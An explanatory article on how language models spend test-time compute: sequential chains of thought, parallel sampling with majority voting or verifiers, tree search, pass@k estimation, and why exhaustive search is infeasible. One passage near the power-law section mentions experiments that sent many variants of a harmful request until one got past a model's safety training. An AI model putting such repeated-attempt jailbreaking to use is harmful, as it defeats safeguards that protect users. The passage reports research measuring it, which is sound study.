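# Search and Sequential Reasoning in Language Models

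## Two ways for a language model to spend more computation

Test-time compute is the computation a language model uses while answering a question, rather than during training. A model can spend more of it in two broad ways. It can extend a single line of reasoning, or it can write many lines of reasoning on the same problem, which then requires a way to choose an answer. The two methods can lead to different results even with the same amount of computation. Researchers disagree about which uses computation more effectively, and for which problems. Their disagreement is harder to follow because papers use a few terms, especially "search", for different procedures.

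### How a model produces text

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. To produce one token, the computer runs the text so far through the model's layers once, in what is called a forward pass. The pass produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. A program turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token, appends it to the text and starts the next pass.

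The number of layers is fixed, so a single pass can carry out only a limited number of calculation steps in a row, however hard the question. If the model first writes two hundred tokens of intermediate text, called a chain of thought, it gets two hundred more passes than if it had to answer in the next token, and each pass can use the tokens already written.

The draw is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how random it is. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ the temperature, the token's probability is

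$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the higher-scoring token has a 73% chance of being picked. At 0.5 it has an 88% chance, and at 2 it has a 62% chance. In the limit of zero temperature, the model always picks the higher-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding, and the same question produces the same text every time. At higher temperatures the model can write different chains for the same question, which is the only reason to ask it more than once.

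### One puzzle, three procedures

A farmyard holds ten animals, all of them hens or rabbits, and they have 28 legs between them. How many rabbits are there? (Four. Four rabbits have 16 legs and six hens have 12.)

One chain might start by supposing there are five rabbits and five hens. They would have 20 + 10 = 30 legs, which is two too many. Replacing a rabbit with a hen removes two legs, so there are four rabbits and six hens, with 16 + 12 = 28 legs. This is sequential reasoning, in which each step of a single chain can use all the steps before it. Here, the size of the error in the first guess determined the correction.

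Now run the model five times from the bare question, at a temperature above zero. This is parallel sampling. Say the five chains end in 4, 4, 8, 4 and 7. The 8 comes from a chain that noticed eight legs more than ten hens would have, and forgot that each rabbit accounts for two of them. The 7 comes from dividing 28 by 4. No chain has access to any other, so the one that ended in 7 gets no help from a neighbour that checked its sum. Something outside the chains now has to choose:

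- Majority voting returns the commonest answer, here 4, with three votes.
- Best-of-n returns whichever of the n samples a verifier scores highest. A verifier is anything that judges whether an answer or a step is correct. For the farmyard, a few lines of code that count legs would do. Elsewhere it may be a proof checker, a set of unit tests for software, or another trained model.

Voting doesn't need a judge, but it works only when the right answer is the most common one. If the chains had ended in 8, 8, 4, 7 and 5, voting would have returned 8, while the leg-counting code would still have found the 4. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) compared voting with a trained verifier on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. Majority voting had a selection error of 24.7%, and the verifier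 reduced it to 3.1%. On problems where most of the samples were right, voting was already near-perfect and the verifier barely improved on it.

The last procedure is tree search, in which the language model only generates possible steps, while a program outside it keeps several partial lines of reasoning and selects which to extend. For the farmyard problem, the program might prompt the model for three possible first steps: suppose all ten animals are hens, divide 28 by 4, or write down two equations. A scorer then rates these steps at, say, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9. The scorer is often a value model, which is trained to estimate how likely a partial solution is to end in a correct answer. The program drops the division, prompts the model for two continuations of each remaining line, has the scorer rate the four results, and repeats this process until a line reaches an answer.

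The three procedures also differ in how long the user waits. Five chains of 100 tokens contain as many tokens as one chain of 500, but the hardware can generate the five chains in parallel, while it must generate the long chain one token at a time. In practice, running chains in parallel saves less time than this comparison suggests. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) identifies the delay from generating many candidates and the difficulty of picking the correct one as the two bottlenecks of parallel sampling. It proposes a verifier that scores all the candidates jointly and allows the run to stop early. On MATH, a set of competition problems, this method matched the best accuracy of the strongest rival verifier with about half the wait.

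Coverage, also written pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct, whether or not anyone can identify the correct one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a recent example on SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code. The model solved 88.0% of the tasks in a single attempt and 99.2% within four. Its predecessor, GPT‑5.6 Sol, solved 55.9% in a single attempt and 68.7% within four.

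If independent attempts at a problem each succeed with probability $p$, at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, gives this as a simple scaling law for repeated sampling. If every task had been equally hard for Sol, the older model, four attempts at 55.9% each would have solved about 96% of the tasks. The actual figure was 68.7%, which means that Sol's failures were concentrated on tasks it almost never solved, where four attempts are not much better than one.

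### What "search" can mean

Search in the strictest sense is exhaustive search, or brute force, which tries every possible line of reasoning up to some length. It will find any solution within that length, provided it can recognise one. The farmyard puzzle has only eleven candidate answers, from no rabbits to ten, so checking them all is easy, but the number of possible lines of reasoning multiplies with every step, which makes trying them all infeasible. *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey of the field by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), treats methods that explore without guidance as conceptual baselines that scale poorly in large reasoning spaces.

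In a looser sense, search means selective exploration by an outside program, and most papers on "search" with language models use the word this way. Tree search fits this sense fully. Parallel sampling fits it only weakly, because the program launches the chains and collects their answers but doesn't steer them in between. Papers don't classify these methods consistently. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026), following a 2024 paper by Snell and colleagues, counts tree search as a *sequential* method, presumably because each round of expansion depends on the last. Readers should therefore check whether a claim that "sequential methods win" refers to a tree or a chain.

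In-context search means trying, rejecting and revising ideas within a single chain of thought. The farmyard chain is a small example, with a first guess of five rabbits, a count of 30 legs and then a correction. In-context search needs no outside program or stored list of branches. The earlier text records the failed attempts.

Backtracking, or returning to an earlier step after a line of reasoning fails, therefore takes two forms. In a tree search, the program usually returns to a saved fragment and leaves the failed continuation out of the model's later inputs. In a chain, the failed attempt stays in the text, where it can inform or clutter every later step.

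A "single-threaded" reasoner does in-context search and neither of the others. Although brute force is infeasible, search can still be feasible because selective exploration never visits most of the paths. Reasoning models do search in the sense that they sometimes try an idea and drop it, but not in the sense that an outside program manages a tree.

Wei and colleagues object in their survey that most chain-of-thought systems follow a single trajectory, which limits recovery from early errors. This objection is fair for a chain that runs straight from the question to an answer, but much less clearly so for one in which the model stops to check its work and starts again. The definition doesn't settle whether this second kind of chain recovers often enough to do without an outside program, so that has to be measured.

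### From prompting trick to product setting

Chain of thought began as a prompting technique. Its forerunners include the "scratchpads" for intermediate computations that *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) traces to Nye and colleagues. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight worked examples in the prompt of PaLM 540B, a large Google model. With no further training, the model set a record on GSM8K, a benchmark of mathematical word problems, beating a specially trained GPT-3 that also used a verifier. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), the instruction "Let's think step by step" is enough to elicit a chain without examples. Within two months of the prompting paper, *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) replaced the single greedy chain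 with a varied sample of chains and a majority vote on their answers, which raised accuracy on all four models in the study. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits Tree of Thoughts, introduced by Yao and colleagues in 2023, with making explicit the idea that the nodes of a search can be whole reasoning steps rather than single tokens.

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, appeared in preview in September 2024 and returned the extra computation to a single chain of thought. A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write long chains of thought. DeepSeek-R1 matched o1's performance at lower cost in January 2025. Since then, companies have been adding parallel work to the long chains. *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app* (Doshi, 2025) described a Google mode that explores several hypotheses at once. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 could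 split a job among up to 100 sub-agents, and K2.6 among up to 300, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) offered both methods as settings of one product. The "max" setting gives the model more time to reason, run checks and revise, and "ultra" coordinates four agents in parallel by default. In October 2026, OpenAI began letting some subscribers send one request to several GPT-6 Pro agents at once, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Begins Rolling Out Parallel Agents to Eligible ChatGPT Pro Users* (2026).

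### The questions in dispute

The clearest disagreement is over whether parallel or sequential computation works better on an equal budget, partly because sources define the budget differently. A 2025 paper by Sharma and Chopra argues that sequentially refined answers, combined in a weighted vote, beat ordinary parallel voting at equal computation (*When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* summarises the claim). Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that parallel agents outperform a single agent that thinks for longer, at a comparable waiting time. Both can be right, because a comparison at equal waiting time allows parallel agents to use more tokens, which a company that cares about delay will accept. The gains that OpenAI lists for its four-agent setting also required more tokens. The score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, rose from 88.8% to 91.9%, and the score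 on BrowseComp, a web-browsing test, rose from 90.4% to 92.2%.

How much depends on the verifier is also unsettled. *Divergent-Convergent Reasoning* (2026) accepts a 2025 result by Setlur and colleagues, that methods with a reliable verification signal can make better use of extra computation than methods without one. The operative word is "reliable". *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026) ran several methods on MATH with the same generator, and with the same verifier wherever a method used one:

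| Method | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| One chain | 30.6% |
| Best-of-64 | 42.4% |
| Majority vote over 64 | 44.6% |
| Beam search (a tree search that keeps the best four partial solutions) | 51.8% |

Best-of-64, which used the verifier to choose among finished solutions, scored slightly below a plain vote that didn't use it. Beam search applied the same verifier to partial solutions and beat both. So a verifier too weak to help choose among finished solutions can apparently still help when applied to partial ones, at least on this benchmark and with this model.

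A more theoretical dispute is about what one long chain of reasoning can do that many short ones cannot. If a calculation needs 400 steps, each dependent on the one before, a chain with room for 100 steps cannot complete it, and neither can a thousand such chains that never exchange results. It is much less clear how many real problems are like this, and how many need only one lucky idea, which a thousand short chains might well produce.

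Researchers also disagree about what training a reasoning model achieves. It may enable the model to find solutions it couldn't find before, or it may make the model reliably produce solutions it previously found only occasionally. Researchers usually distinguish the two by measuring coverage, because a gain in reliability alone would raise pass@1 but leave pass@k roughly unchanged for large k. Meta reports that both pass@1 and pass@16 rose during Muse Spark's reinforcement learning. However, these results are for the training problems, and sixteen attempts is a small sample for showing that the model couldn't find a solution before.

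## Why trying every line of reasoning is infeasible

Most problems worth giving to a language model have far more possible answers than the farmyard puzzle's eleven. The usual argument that nobody can try every line of reasoning on them rests on four assumptions:

1. A line of reasoning is a sequence of steps, with several options at each step.
2. Every sequence is a separate attempt, and trying one reveals nothing about the others.
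3. Nobody can tell that a line has failed until it is finished.
4. There are many steps and many options.

If each of n steps has b options, there are bⁿ possible lines of reasoning. Ten options at each of thirty steps give 10³⁰ lines. A computer that tried a billion lines a second would need about 30 trillion years to try them all, more than two thousand times the age of the universe.

Counting tokens instead of steps gives a far larger number. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) describes the space of possible outputs as growing like |V|ᴺ, for a vocabulary of |V| tokens and a text of N tokens. If each of the thirty steps takes 20 tokens and the vocabulary holds 100,000, there are 10³⁰⁰⁰ possible texts. Almost all of them are gibberish, so counting steps gives a fairer estimate.

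### What guidance by the model changes

A language model doesn't choose blindly among the options. Suppose that each step is right with probability p, given that all the earlier steps were right. A chain of n steps is then right with probability pⁿ, and it takes 1/pⁿ samples on average to get one good chain. For thirty steps:

| Chance that a step is right | Chance that the whole chain is right | Average samples needed |
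|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 10³⁰ | 10³⁰ |
| 0.5 | about 1 in a billion | about a billion |
| 0.9 | 4.2% | 24 |
| 0.99 | 74% | 1.4 |

The top row shows the results of blind guessing when one option in ten is right. In effect, 1/p replaces b, so training that raises p from 0.5 to 0.9 helps more than any plausible increase in hardware would.

Yang and colleagues measured the "branching factor" of language models, which is the effective number of plausible next tokens, averaged over a text. Tuning a raw model into an assistant lowered it by a factor of two to five overall, and in the most extreme case from 12 to 1.2 at the start of the output. Even 1.2 options per token, kept up for 600 tokens, would give about 10⁴⁷ possible texts. That is still far too many to try, but sampling works when the right lines of reasoning are among the likely ones.

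The formula pⁿ is also used to argue that language models become unreliable over long texts. If every token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a text of 100 tokens is free of errors only 37% of the time, and longer texts are worse. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) attributes this argument to the AI researcher Yann LeCun and argues in response that only 5–10% of tokens carry most of the risk, so the exponent should count these key decisions. At 1% error each, 30 key decisions are all correct 74% of the time, whereas 600 equally risky tokens are all correct 0.2% of the time. The paper's model is a plausible reading of other people's results, but its error rates have not yet been measured together on a single benchmark.

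*Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) objects that pⁿ assumes independent errors, and that the true chance of a perfect output can be lower or higher. But the formula doesn't require full independence. With p defined as above, later mistakes don't matter, because the first has already spoiled the chain. However, pⁿ overestimates the chance of success if p falls as the chain grows. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found this on repetitive tasks, where accuracy dropped faster than it would with a constant error rate. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) also found that step accuracy varies over long tasks, but noted that models may correct their mistakes, which improves their chance of success. When accuracy is already high, small gains let a model complete much longer chains. With a constant p of 0.99, a model has even odds of completing 69 steps,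 and with 0.999 it has even odds of completing 693.

### A check after every step

In the earlier case, where p is 0.5, a good thirty-step chain takes a billion samples. With a perfect check after every step, only the step that failed has to be retried. Each step then takes two attempts on average, so thirty steps take about 60.

Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, prove the general version for a string of D coin flips that must all come out as zero. Guessing whole strings takes D·2ᴰ calls to the generator on average, while checking after each token takes 2D. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, use a monkey at a typewriter to make the same point about how often to check: the expected number of attempts grows exponentially with the gap between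 checks. For the thirty-step chain:

| Perfect check | Average steps generated |
|---|---|
| After every step | 60 |
| After every 5 steps | 960 |
| After every 10 steps | about 31,000 |
| Only at the end | about 32 billion |

The perfect check that Botta and colleagues assume can decide whether a partial answer can still be completed to a correct one. This is much more than checking that a step is valid. A proof checker can confirm that a line follows from the lines before it, but many valid lines bring the proof no closer to completion. Botta and colleagues show that without such a check, some tasks require exponentially many calls with any algorithm. Their example hides a secret string in the generator's behaviour, and a nearly correct guess gives no clue to it.

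Real checks also let errors through, and retrying doesn't fix that. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate how rare these errors must be in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* Guaranteeing a fully correct chain 95% of the time requires that fewer than about 0.17% of accepted steps be wrong for a thirty-step chain, and fewer than about 0.05% for a hundred-step chain. In their hypothetical hundred-step example, the check rejects half of all attempts and 0.02% of accepted steps are wrong. The task then succeeds more than 95% of the time, in fewer than 200 attempts on average. These are worst-case guarantees, so a system that can repair an accepted error could use a weaker check.

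Trained verifiers may not reach this standard on hard problems, where a low p makes checking most valuable. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that verifiers blocked the search most often when few of the candidate paths were valid, as is the case on these problems.

Voting can sometimes replace a verifier. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving disks between pegs, with twenty disks and 1,048,575 moves. A model with a 1% error rate per move would fail, on average, after about a hundred moves. The paper's system sampled each move repeatedly until one answer led every other by a fixed number of votes, and it finished without a mistake. By the paper's formula, if each sample has a 99% chance of giving the right move, requiring a lead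 of three votes gives only about a one-in-three chance of a perfect run, while requiring a lead of four gives a 99% chance. But the division into steps was given in advance, so the experiment tested only whether the models could execute the steps, not whether they could discover what kind of step should come next.

### Where the assumptions fail

Many different texts express the same idea. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, examined more than a million tokens that the model Qwen3-8B wrote while solving problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. At about half the positions, the next token was almost certain. They describe the most uncertain tokens, such as "suppose" and "however", as forks in the reasoning. But *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that fewer than 10% of high-uncertainty tokens served planning, and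 that most of the rest varied only the wording or the details of a calculation. If that is right, a chain of several hundred tokens may contain only one or two dozen real decisions.

A tree search can avoid repeated work by merging steps that mean the same thing. *Semantic Exploration with Adaptive Gating for Efficient Problem Solving with Language Models* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two sub-questions that ask, in different words, how many pages Julie read yesterday. A normal tree search explores both. On GSM8K, with one Llama model, the paper's merging search needed 83 model calls per problem and was slightly more accurate than a comparable tree search that needed 128.

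*Chopping Trees* (2025) reports a much larger cut on MATH500, a sample of 500 MATH problems. The number of generated steps per problem fell from 214 to 31, with almost no loss of accuracy. On GSM8K, the same small model's accuracy fell by five percentage points. Similar sentences can differ logically, so a program that merges them may discard the one that works. Merging also reduces only b, the number of options at each step. If ten options shrink to three distinct ideas, thirty steps still give about 200 trillion lines of reasoning.

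A search can save even more when different paths reach the same place. In a street grid 15 blocks by 15, there are about 155 million shortest routes between opposite corners but only 256 crossings. A program that remembers which crossings it has visited never has to list the routes. *ChainPrune* (2026) found that equivalent intermediate steps also occur often across different sampled text solutions, and it reuses the best continuation from each. It is hard, though, to recognise when two paragraphs of half-finished algebra amount to the same position.

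Early rejection can be even more powerful. In Sudoku, one repeated digit in a row rules out every way of completing the board. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) used hard puzzles with about 20 of the 81 cells filled in, which leaves about 10⁵⁸ ways to put digits in the other 61. Yet a conventional program that eliminated digits using seven common human strategies, and guessed only when those ran out, solved 98% of the three million puzzles in the paper's dataset.

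Some search spaces are small. In the version of Countdown that Qin and colleagues used, the player must use every number once. With four numbers, there are six pairs to combine and four operations, which gives 24 possible first moves, then 12 second moves and 4 third moves, for a total of 1,152 paths. A computer can try them all in an instant. Five numbers give 46,080 paths and ten give about 670 trillion, so a result on small Countdown puzzles is weak evidence about problems where listing every path is infeasible.

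### What the argument rules out

The argument rules out exhaustive search when there are many lines of reasoning, most of them differ in substance, and none can be judged before it ends. It does not rule out tree search, in-context search, or parallel sampling from a model whose steps are usually right. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) even defines reasoning as a kind of search, in which each step depends on the state reached so far and the process stops when it meets its goal. A reasoner of that kind may visit only a few dozen states.

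Botta and colleagues show that generating a valid answer can be NP-hard even when checking a finished one is easy. Their example is picking numbers from a list so that they add up to an exact total. No known method solves NP-hard problems quickly in every case, so a shortcut may not exist.

### The case for search

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) seems to conflict with the claim that exhaustive search is infeasible. It concludes from seventy years of AI research that search and learning are the two methods that seem to scale without limit. Researchers kept building human knowledge into their programs, and general methods that could use more computation kept beating those programs. The program that defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. The same pattern occurred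 in Go twenty years later.

But the search that succeeded was guided. Sutton's own account of Go credits a value function, the board-game counterpart of a value model, which the programs learned by playing against themselves. Cheaper computation alone extends the search only slowly, because the number of lines grows as bⁿ. If the price of computation halved every two years, a program trying ten options per step could look one step further about every six and a half years. Learning lowers b, the number of options the program tries at each step. So the essay supports scaling search and learning together, not listing every line.

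*Reasoning is not search*, a blog post, extends the reply. It argues that human chess players look for constraints and keep adding them until there is little left to search. Its example is a game the author played online. The author was behind in material and needed to move a rook to open an attack on the enemy king. Most rook moves allowed the same defence, which left three to consider. One of those let the opponent give up the queen on good terms, so the author chose between the other two and played a rook sacrifice. After that, nearly every move was forced until checkmate.

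A commenter objected that chess programs do this too. With alpha-beta pruning, a program stops examining a move once it finds a reply that makes the move worse than one it already has, so guessing well which moves to try first can leave little to search. The author answered that people exploit structure specific to the problem, sometimes structure they have never seen before, and that programs still search orders of magnitude more positions than people do. One remembered game is weak evidence about human reasoning in general, but the Sudoku result shows the same mechanism in a program, without relying on introspection.

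### Exponential cost as a warning sign

The published results of reasoning models don't clearly show whether they escape brute force. When OpenAI introduced o1, it published a chart in which accuracy on AIME rose in a nearly straight line as test-time compute increased. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) that the compute axis was logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the compute by a roughly constant factor. Ord calls this exponential growth "the characteristic signature of brute force".

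Repeated sampling could produce such a line. Suppose p is 0.5 and the problems in a test are spread evenly between those needing one difficult step and those needing thirty. Each doubling of the number of samples then lets the model solve problems with one more difficult step, so the score rises by about the same amount each time. Ord compares o1's chart with measured results from repeated sampling, which also looked roughly straight between about 20% and 80%.

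Ord does not claim that o1 and its successor o3 use brute force, since more refined methods can also require exponentially more computation. He guessed that o1 did better than brute force, because otherwise it probably wouldn't have taken so long to develop, but the charts couldn't show this. The o3 results on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, were similarly inconclusive. o3 scored much higher than o1, but its high-compute setting used over a thousand times as much computation as o1's lowest setting and cost about $3,000 per task.

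On a chart of performance against compute, a better method would produce a steeper line or a higher ceiling. For example, alpha-beta pruning halves the exponent in game search, which would reduce 10³⁰ possibilities to 10¹⁵ and double the slope on a chart like o1's. Ord argues that to show such an improvement, a company should plot its model alongside brute-force sampling and human performance over the same range of compute. OpenAI's o1 chart included neither comparison and had no numbers on its compute axis.

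## Sampling many independent answers

Parallel sampling helps only if at least one chain reaches a correct answer and someone or something then recognises it. Finding a correct answer has usually been much easier than recognising one.

### How to estimate pass@k

The direct way to measure pass@k is to draw k samples for each problem and count the problems with at least one correct answer. The result is noisy, because another k samples might give a different count. It is better to draw a larger number of samples, N, and work out how often a random k of them would include a correct one. If $C_i$ of the N samples for problem i are correct and there are P problems, then

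$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\left(1 - \frac{\binom{N-C_i}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}\right).$$

The fraction is the number of ways to choose k wrong samples, divided by the number of ways to choose any k. If 2 of 10 samples are correct and k is 3, there are 120 ways to choose three samples, and 56 of them contain only wrong answers, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. This formula gives the correct coverage on average. Putting the observed success rate of 20% into the shorter formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ gives 49%, and this method underestimates coverage on average. Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the longer formula in 2021, in a paper on models that write code.

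### Ten thousand attempts per problem

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, used this estimator to see how much repeated sampling could help. They took 128 random problems each from GSM8K and MATH, 130 competition problems written in Lean (a language in which a program can check proofs), the programming problems of CodeContests, and SWE-bench Lite, a set of real GitHub issues. On the first four sets, two Llama 3 models wrote 10,000 samples per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct made 250 attempts per issue, and each attempt was a whole session of reading and editing code with software tools.

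Coverage rose on all five. On SWE-bench Lite, it rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% in a single attempt. Some much weaker models gained even more in relative terms. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, went from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests with 10,000 samples, and the even smaller Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH.

The 57% may be inflated by lucky guesses. On MATH, a sample counts as correct if its final answer is right, and many of the answers are small whole numbers that a weak model could hit by chance in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues checked some reasoning by hand, but for a stronger model on easier problems. They looked at 105 chains by Llama-3-8B-Instruct that ended in the right answer on GSM8K, and over 90% were sound. Luck is a much less plausible explanation for the gains on code and Lean proofs, where guessing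 a final number isn't enough.

None of the eight Pythia models, the largest of which has 12 billion parameters, solved any CodeContests problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code. Any model that gives every possible text some probability would eventually write a correct program, but that can take far more attempts than anyone could run.

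Sampling a cheap model repeatedly can also cost less than sampling an expensive one once. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for about $11 in total, while one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. Whether a smaller model does better depends on the task. At equal computation, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model had higher coverage than the 70-billion-parameter one on both sets of word problems and on the Lean problems, but the larger model almost always had higher coverage on CodeContests.

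### Why coverage follows a power law

Brown and colleagues found that they could describe most of their coverage curves with a simple formula, in which c is coverage, k is the number of samples, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and benchmark:

$$c \approx \exp(a\,k^{b}).$$

Both constants are negative, so coverage approaches 100% as k grows. Under the formula, once coverage is high, the share of unsolved problems falls as a power of k. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, coverage was 82.9% with 100 samples and 98.44% with 10,000, or all but two of the 128 problems. Taking a hundred times as many samples therefore reduced the unsolved share by a factor of about 11. Fitting the formula to these two points gives b ≈ −0.54.

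The law is only approximate. Extending the same curve backwards would give 11% with one sample and 52% with ten, but *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports 27% and 61% from the same data. A fit to the whole curve would be more accurate at the start and less accurate elsewhere. Brown and colleagues note that some of their curves, such as this model's on the Lean problems, don't follow the formula closely.

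The appearance of a power law is also a little strange, because the failure rate on a single problem falls exponentially. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 0.5, that chance is 0.2% after nine attempts and about 10⁻³⁰ after 99. One might expect the average of many such curves to be steep too.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced the slower fall to the hardest problems. Suppose a benchmark's success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate after k attempts is then exactly

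$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,dp = \frac{1}{k+1},$$

which is 10% after nine attempts and 1% after 99. Nearly all the problems with a decent success rate are solved by then. What remains is mostly problems with p below about 1/k, and these make up about 1/k of the benchmark. Ten times as many samples therefore leave a tenth as many problems, even though each one, taken alone, gives way exponentially.

More generally, if the share of problems with a success rate below p shrinks like $p^{\beta}$ near zero, the average failure rate falls like $k^{-\beta}$, where β is −b in the coverage law. Schaeffer and colleagues prove this and, under mild conditions, its converse. With β = 0.5, close to the MATH example, cutting failures tenfold takes a hundred times as many samples.

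Their data from Pythia models on 128 MATH problems fit this explanation. Failure fell exponentially on each problem, and the success rates had the required pile-up near zero. They also examined an exception from experiments that sent models many variations of a harmful request until one got past the safety training. The success rate followed a power law for most models but rose faster for Llama 3 8B. Every prompt worked on that model within the budget, so no tail of nearly impossible cases slowed the average.

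A second model can only partly fill in what the first one misses, because models tend to fail on the same problems. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B across MATH problems. Splitting the samples between them would have added about five percentage points of coverage if their failures had been independent, but it added only 1.6. In SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of 500 GitHub issues, there were 26 issues that none of 175 submitted systems solved.

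### Why voting stops improving

Brown and colleagues increased the number of samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 100 to 10,000 per MATH problem, which raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.44%. They also tried to pick an answer from the samples without access to the solutions, using majority voting, best-of-n with a reward model (a model trained to score answers), and a vote that weighted each sample by its reward score. Over the same range, the largest improvement in accuracy from any of these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

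For voting this is what one should expect. As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes settles at the probability with which the model produces it, and the vote returns the model's most probable answer. Rare correct answers make no difference. If a problem attracts only two answers, the chance that the vote picks the correct one is:

| Correct answer's share of samples | 1 sample | 5 samples | 101 samples |
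|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 68% | 98% |
| 40% | 40% | 32% | 2% |

So voting makes a model more accurate on questions it usually gets right and less accurate on questions it usually gets wrong. With more than two possible answers, the correct one can win with less than half the votes, as long as no single wrong answer gets more.

In an extreme case from *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) sampled Gemini 1.5 Pro 200 times on an AIME 2024 problem whose answer is 601. One sample gave the answer 601, and 124 gave the answer 1. Across all their AIME problems, voting over 10,000 samples was no more accurate than voting over 50. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* examined only the GSM8K problems where correct samples were in the minority. Voting got 19.3% of them right, slightly less than picking a sample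 at random.

Newer reasoning models make consistent mistakes too. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) sampled gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, 80 times on each of 3,600 questions from SuperGPQA, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options. At its highest effort setting, the model missed the right option in all 80 attempts on 650 questions, though 80 random guesses would almost always have included it.

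Voting can also fail when a question has many valid answers, as *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) found on causal reasoning tasks. An exact-match vote splits the count among the valid answers, so a wrong answer can win. Samples of proofs or long programs rarely match exactly, so the vote gives little basis for choosing one.

A verifier can identify a correct answer even when few samples reach it. In the AIME example, Zhao and colleagues had Gemini check each solution repeatedly, and the average score was 0.98 for the solution that gave 601 and 0.36 for those that gave 1. On their 15-problem AIME test, this method solved eight problems and voting solved four. That was a single run on a few problems, but checking also beat voting on three larger benchmarks.

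They also noticed that checking became more accurate as the pool grew, even on problems where the pool already contained a correct answer. A larger pool gives the verifier more wrong answers to mistake for correct ones, but it is also more likely to contain a correct solution written clearly enough to score well.

### How an imperfect verifier caps the gain

Suppose a model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts, and a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. In a hundred attempts, about ten answers are correct and ninety are wrong, and the verifier accepts about nine of each. If the system submits one of the accepted answers at random, it is right about half the time, and sampling more attempts doesn't improve those odds.

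Iyengar gives the exact formula. Let p be the model's success rate, t the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The chance that it accepts any given sample is s = tp + f(1 − p), and the chance of submitting a correct answer after N samples is

$$S_N = \frac{tp}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right).$$

The part in brackets is the chance that the verifier has accepted anything at all, and it rises to 1. The fraction in front is the cap. For the example, and for a stricter verifier that accepts only 1% of wrong answers:

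| Samples | Coverage | Success, 10% of wrong answers accepted | Success, 1% of wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 9% |
| 5 | 41% | 31% | 37% |
| 10 | 65% | 43% | 59% |
| 20 | 88% | 49% | 80% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 50% | 91% |

The cap is lower on harder problems, where repeated sampling is most attractive. If the model succeeds in only 1% of attempts, the first verifier caps success at 8% and the stricter one at 48%.

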